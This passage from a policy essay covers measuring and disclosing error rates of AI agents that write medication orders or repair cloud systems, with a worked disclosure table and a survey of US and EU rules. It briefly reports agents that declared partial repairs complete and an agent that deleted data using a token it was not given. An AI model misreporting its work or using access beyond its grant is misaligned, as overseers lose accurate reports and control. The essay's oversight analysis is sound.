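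Suppose the agent gets 2% of orders wrong, the software limits block a quarter of those, and reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors of the kind the limits let pass. Then 2% × 0.75 × 0.70, or 1.05%, of orders are wrong and get past both checks. With only 100 planted errors, the true figure could be from about 0.9% to 1.2%, even if the first two rates are exact. The hospital should also repeat the calculation for severe errors alone, since reviewers may catch those more or less often than minor ones.

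A cloud company would do the same with injected faults and planted bad repairs. It should also press the stop button halfway through a repair, count the changes the agent makes afterwards, and time how long engineers take to restore the system. If the limits block too many good repairs, the company can widen them one operation at a time and test again.

Testing should continue after deployment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's everyday output to see whether its users still catch them. It also suggests rotating people between tasks and having them regularly work without AI, so that they keep the skill to judge the agent's work. In a hospital, if a clinician approved an order containing a planted error, software would have to intercept it before it reached the pharmacy. The hospital would first need to test that software on orders that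 would be harmless if they got through.

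## Disclosing error rates, and what the rules require

A hospital or cloud company can test an agent with its own reviewers and limits, but it depends on vendors' disclosures to decide which agents are worth testing. Vendors mostly publish a benchmark score or a total of completed jobs. A buyer also needs to know exactly what the vendor tested, what happened to every task the agent received, and how serious the failures were.

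### A disclosure for one invented agent

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews the evidence on agents that change things outside a chat window and proposes a minimum standard for reporting it. An evaluation should identify the exact model, harness and test conditions, and report repeated trials, costs, human interventions and the severity of failures. Once an agent is in use, its operator should count the tasks the agent attempted, declined, escalated or abandoned, and the results that people corrected or reversed. The paper does not test whether these figures would help buyers choose better.

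The table below applies their proposal to a hypothetical agent that writes medication orders. Three hospitals gave it 20,000 requests over six months, and a clinician approved each order before it took effect.

| Item | Disclosure | What a seller could otherwise hide |
|---|---|---|
| Version and permissions | Model of March 2, harness 3.1, memory off. The agent could create orders up to a maximum dose but not cancel them. | The results came from a stronger model or different tools. |
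| All requests | The agent wrote 16,800 orders, declined 800 requests, escalated 2,200 and abandoned 200. | The agent avoided the hard cases. |
| Corrections and reversals | Clinicians corrected 420 orders before they took effect and reversed 84 afterwards. | People fixed the agent's mistakes. |
| Audit of the other 16,296 orders | Outside pharmacists found 10 errors in a random 2,000 (0.5%, 95% interval 0.2% to 0.9%). | Some mistakes went unnoticed. |
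| Known errors by severity, with 95% intervals | Minor: 450 (2.7%, 2.4% to 2.9%). Moderate: 48 (0.29%, 0.21% to 0.38%). Severe: 6 (0.036%, 0.013% to 0.078%). | A few dangerous orders were among many trivial errors. |
| Write actions alone | In tests before release, the agent passed 690 of 700 reading tasks and 270 of 300 writing tasks. | An overall score of 96% concealed a 90% score on writing. |
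| Repeated runs | It passed 243 of the 300 writing tasks (81%) on all five attempts. | The agent sometimes fails tasks it has passed. |
| Patients covered | Adults on medical and surgical wards, with no children or pregnant patients. Errors affected 5.1% of 672 orders for patients with severe kidney disease, against 3.0% overall. | The agent does worse for some patients, or nobody tested it on them. |
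| Human work | Staff spent 337 hours on approvals and on the requests the agent handed back, about a minute per request. | The success rate depended on a lot of labor. |
| Changes since the test | The vendor replaced the model on October 14 and has repeated only the tests from before release. | The live results belong to an older product. |

From these results, a seller could truthfully advertise 99.5% (of orders, those nobody reversed), 97.0% (of orders, those nobody corrected or reversed) or 81.5% (of all requests, those that ended in an order nobody changed). The 81.5% isn't the agent's true accuracy either, because it leaves out requests the agent handed to a person, which is often the right thing to do with a doubtful order.

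If the audited sample is representative, about 81 of the 16,296 unchanged orders were also wrong, though the figure could be anywhere from 39 to 150. Adding the 504 known errors brings the agent's error rate to about 3.5%. (This counts every correction and reversal as an error. A real disclosure should separate out the cases where a clinician merely preferred something else.)

A buyer also needs to consider the agent's permissions when reading the results. Clinicians stopped 420 wrong orders from taking effect, so a hospital that let the same agent act without approval could expect about six times as many known errors to take effect.

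A disclosure for a cloud agent would have the same structure. It would list types of system instead of groups of patients, count rollbacks and repairs that failed within a week, and measure severity by minutes of downtime and the amount of data lost. Microsoft's total of 35,000 mitigated incidents would be only one entry in such a table.

The vendor also has to define its terms. Zhu and Cai distinguish between tasks that an agent attempted, completed technically, completed within policy, and completed according to evidence from outside the agent. The last category is the most important to require, because the agents in Incident-Arena often declared partial repairs complete.

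### What a count of every case can reveal

Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, has a pilot called WISeR in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the total to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests the AI had not approved.

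A cautious system should pass doubtful requests to people, so that 58% is not an error rate. The figures also don't show how many of the AI's own approvals were wrong. But a buyer can learn much more from them than from an accuracy score, including how much of the work still falls to people. According to the records, in the first three months Medicare's administrators also sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors without announcing it. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, so a disclosure should also state how the seller makes money from the agent's decisions.

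### Whether the records support the count

If a hospital's log doesn't link a canceled order to the agent that wrote it, nobody can count that order as reversed. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, tests whether an agent's records contain enough evidence to reconstruct a particular decision. The records should establish eight things:

- who acted
- on whose authority
- what action somebody requested, and what the agent was allowed to do and did
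- which policy applied
- what information the decision relied on
- which data or systems the action touched
- which versions of the model, prompt and tools were running
- how strongly the evidence can be verified

Solozobov created 64 synthetic cases in eight record formats and removed or corrupted evidence in most of them. A check for an activity trace and a check for a valid format each wrongly approved 75% of the cases, and a check for a signed ledger wrongly approved 50%. All three checks approved every case in which Solozobov had removed the evidence of who authorized an action.

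These percentages partly reflect the test design. Only 8 of the 64 cases were complete, so a check that approved everything would have been wrong 87.5% of the time. Two stricter checks approved no incomplete records. Solozobov's scoring program also approved none, but it classified only 56% of the individual properties correctly. Its accuracy was lowest, at 25%, on what the agent was asked to do, what it was allowed to do, and what it did. Counting write actions requires that information. The results show that simple checks can miss these gaps, but they don't measure how common the gaps are in real logs.

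A buyer can use the eight questions without the benchmark. The buyer could pick 20 of the agent's orders at random, including some that staff reversed, and ask the vendor to answer all eight questions from the log alone. If the vendor can't, its counts of corrections and reversals are doubtful.

### Injury crashes per mile

Driverless cars offer a model for reporting harm in relation to use. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June. The company found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo did the analysis itself, but outsiders can check part of it because federal regulators require operators to report crashes.

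Even this comparison is uncertain. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers covering the same distance would have about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison. The human baseline also depends on which roads the analysts choose and how they estimate unreported minor crashes. The miles cover several versions of the software, so the total is weaker evidence about the current version. The comparison also omits dangerous behavior that injures nobody. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, although Waymo said there were no injuries.

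A vendor of clinical agents could report severe ordering errors per 10,000 orders and compare its rate with that of clinicians on the same wards. This would be harder than the comparison for cars because a wrong order can go unnoticed for months, while crashes that injure people are hard to miss. Orders also vary more in danger than miles do, so an agent that renews vitamins would look safer than a doctor who prescribes chemotherapy. A fair comparison would have to cover the same types of order and check both groups' work for errors equally thoroughly.

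### What the rules require in December 2026

Roberts and Kowalczyk write that most current rules still describe systems that produce output for an expert to evaluate, and have not yet been updated for systems that act. This is largely true of the main rules.

| Rule | Does it cover an agent that writes? | Does it require error rates? | Would a benchmark score be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption for decision support | Drafts for a clinician may qualify, but unreviewed orders probably don't | No | The exemption requires no score |
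| FDA device review | Yes, if the agent counts as a medical device | Usually evidence of performance, but no general limit on errors | Probably not on its own |
| US health IT certification, until December 28 | Unclear | Performance information, but no failure counts by severity | Possibly |
| US health IT certification, from December 28 | The AI disclosure duty ends | No | No score needed |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (not yet in force) | Many clinical agents, few cloud agents | A stated level of accuracy | Only if the test fits the intended use |
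| EU incident reporting for cloud providers | Yes, if the outage is large enough | No, only individual incidents | No |
| US cyber incident reporting | Probably not, if the agent had authority to act | No, only individual incidents | No |

### The FDA and software that acts

In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. The FDA's January 2026 guidance interprets the exemption less strictly, for example for some software that offers a single recommendation, but the software must still give its recommendations to a professional.

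An agent that drafts an order for a doctor may therefore be exempt. If it places the order itself, no professional reviews the recommendation first, and the FDA could treat the agent as a device. An agent that only books appointments would probably be exempt under a separate provision for administrative software. This is a little perverse, because a vendor can avoid FDA review by adding an approval button, even if the person who clicks it rarely catches an error.

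The maker of a device that needs FDA review must provide evidence suited to the device's intended use. A MedAgentBench score could support an application but would probably not be enough. The FDA has not set a general error rate for agents.

The FDA also has a procedure for software that changes after approval, when the deployed agent may no longer be the one that was tested. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This suits a planned retraining better than a switch to another company's new model, whose behavior is hard to describe in advance.

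Device makers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, generally within 30 days. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths and serious injuries, and they normally report the injuries to the maker. Like other incident reports, these don't include how many times the device was used.

### The end of the federal AI label

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification program for health record software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals nonetheless use certified products. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including who funded it, what data it was trained on, how its developer validated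 it and how well it performs.

This label never fit agents well. Its definition of a predictive tool covers technology "intended to support decision-making", which leaves it unclear whether software that acts on its own decisions counts. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the rule excludes simpler, rule-based tools that start an action without the user's knowledge. A vendor could probably have entered a benchmark score as evidence of performance.

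ONC's new rule, HTI-5, removes the label and the duty to apply risk management to these tools on December 28. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA is responsible for the safety of algorithms. Reed Smith, a law firm, says the proposal also cited the White House's deregulatory approach to AI.

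ONC is probably right about clinicians, but a large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the label. Some pointed out that the label's real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. The appeal to the FDA is weaker still, because many decision-support tools fall outside device review.

In the same rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC plans to focus future certification on FHIR interfaces that "move beyond read-only interactions". Certified software may therefore make it easier for agents to write to records just as vendors stop having to disclose how their AI performs. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed the rule in general terms.

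Hospitals can still ask for the information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the 31 items at purchase and with every model update, and keeping a local record of which outputs staff reverse and how long each review takes. For an agent with write access, the hospital should add the counts in the invented disclosure, because the old label didn't include them.

### Accuracy and incidents under European law

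The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an error rate. The maker of a high-risk system must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, along with the metrics used to measure it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. The maker must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance for its intended purpose. A benchmark score could appear in those instructions, but a test of ten kinds of task would not cover an agent sold for general ordering. The act doesn't specifically require separate results for write actions or a count of escalated tasks.

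A clinical agent is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment under EU law. Most software that informs treatment needs this assessment. Few cloud agents would be high-risk. The act covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, and its recitals give the example of fire alarm controls in cloud computing centers. An agent that restarts a failing service is probably not a safety component.

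None of these duties applies to vendors yet. Solozobov, writing in May 2026, gives the postponed dates as December 2, 2027, for uses the act lists separately, such as critical infrastructure, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital that buys an agent this winter could therefore use it for more than a year and a half before the vendor has to state its accuracy.

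Cloud providers in the EU already have to report significant incidents under the NIS2 directive. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An unplanned outage counts as significant if a cloud service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, so an outage caused by an agent's bad repair could have to be reported. The final report should give the likely root cause, but it goes to the authorities, so other customers may never learn that an agent was involved.

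The United States has no general equivalent for cloud outages. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the responsible agency postponed the detailed rule to 2026. The law covers events that occur "without lawful authority", so a mistaken repair by an agent with permission to make it would probably not qualify, however long the outage lasted. The PocketOS deletion would be harder to classify, because the agent used a token that nobody had given it for that task. Most American customers will learn about an agent's mistakes only if their contracts require the provider to tell them.

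### Voluntary schemes in health care

The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, publishes a standard model card. It covers a tool's intended use, its known risks, and its results on usefulness, fairness and safety. Hospitals could therefore keep requesting the card after the federal label ends. A vendor could still report benchmark scores as the results, and the card sets no pass mark.

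In September 2025, the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends that hospitals test tools locally, monitor them after deployment and report safety events confidentially. These practices would help with agents too, but the guidance sets no acceptable error rate. Hospitals don't need to follow it to keep their accreditation.

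### Objections to disclosure

Vendors could game the figures by labeling failures as escalations or choosing hospitals with easy patients. Requiring them to publish all the counts together would make this harder. An agent that escalates every difficult order will make fewer errors, but the counts will show more escalations and staff hours. Someone outside the company should still grade severity and audit the unchanged orders, because a vendor could easily skew those judgments.

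Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to disclosure. A vendor can identify a prompt by its version number without publishing the text, and customers already have to know the agent's permissions to grant them. Vendors also publish usage totals when these make the product look good, and a count of reversed actions reveals no more about how the product works than a count of completed ones.

Small hospitals may have nobody who can interpret a confidence interval, so the vendor should translate the rates into expected events. At the invented agent's rate, a hospital with 200 orders a day would see about 26 severe wrong orders a year, including any that clinicians would catch, though the number could be as low as 10 or as high as 57. Small hospitals could also share the cost of an expert reviewer, as many already share purchasing, but each hospital would still have to check whether its patients resemble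 those in the disclosure.

Fear of lawsuits is a harder objection to answer. Federal law keeps much of what hospitals send to patient safety organizations such as ECRI out of court, but it would not protect a vendor's published error rates. A hospital that knew an agent's severe error rate and deployed it anyway might also be easier to sue than one that never asked. Buyers therefore have a reason not to ask for error rates, which is a good argument for requiring disclosure by law instead of leaving it to contracts.
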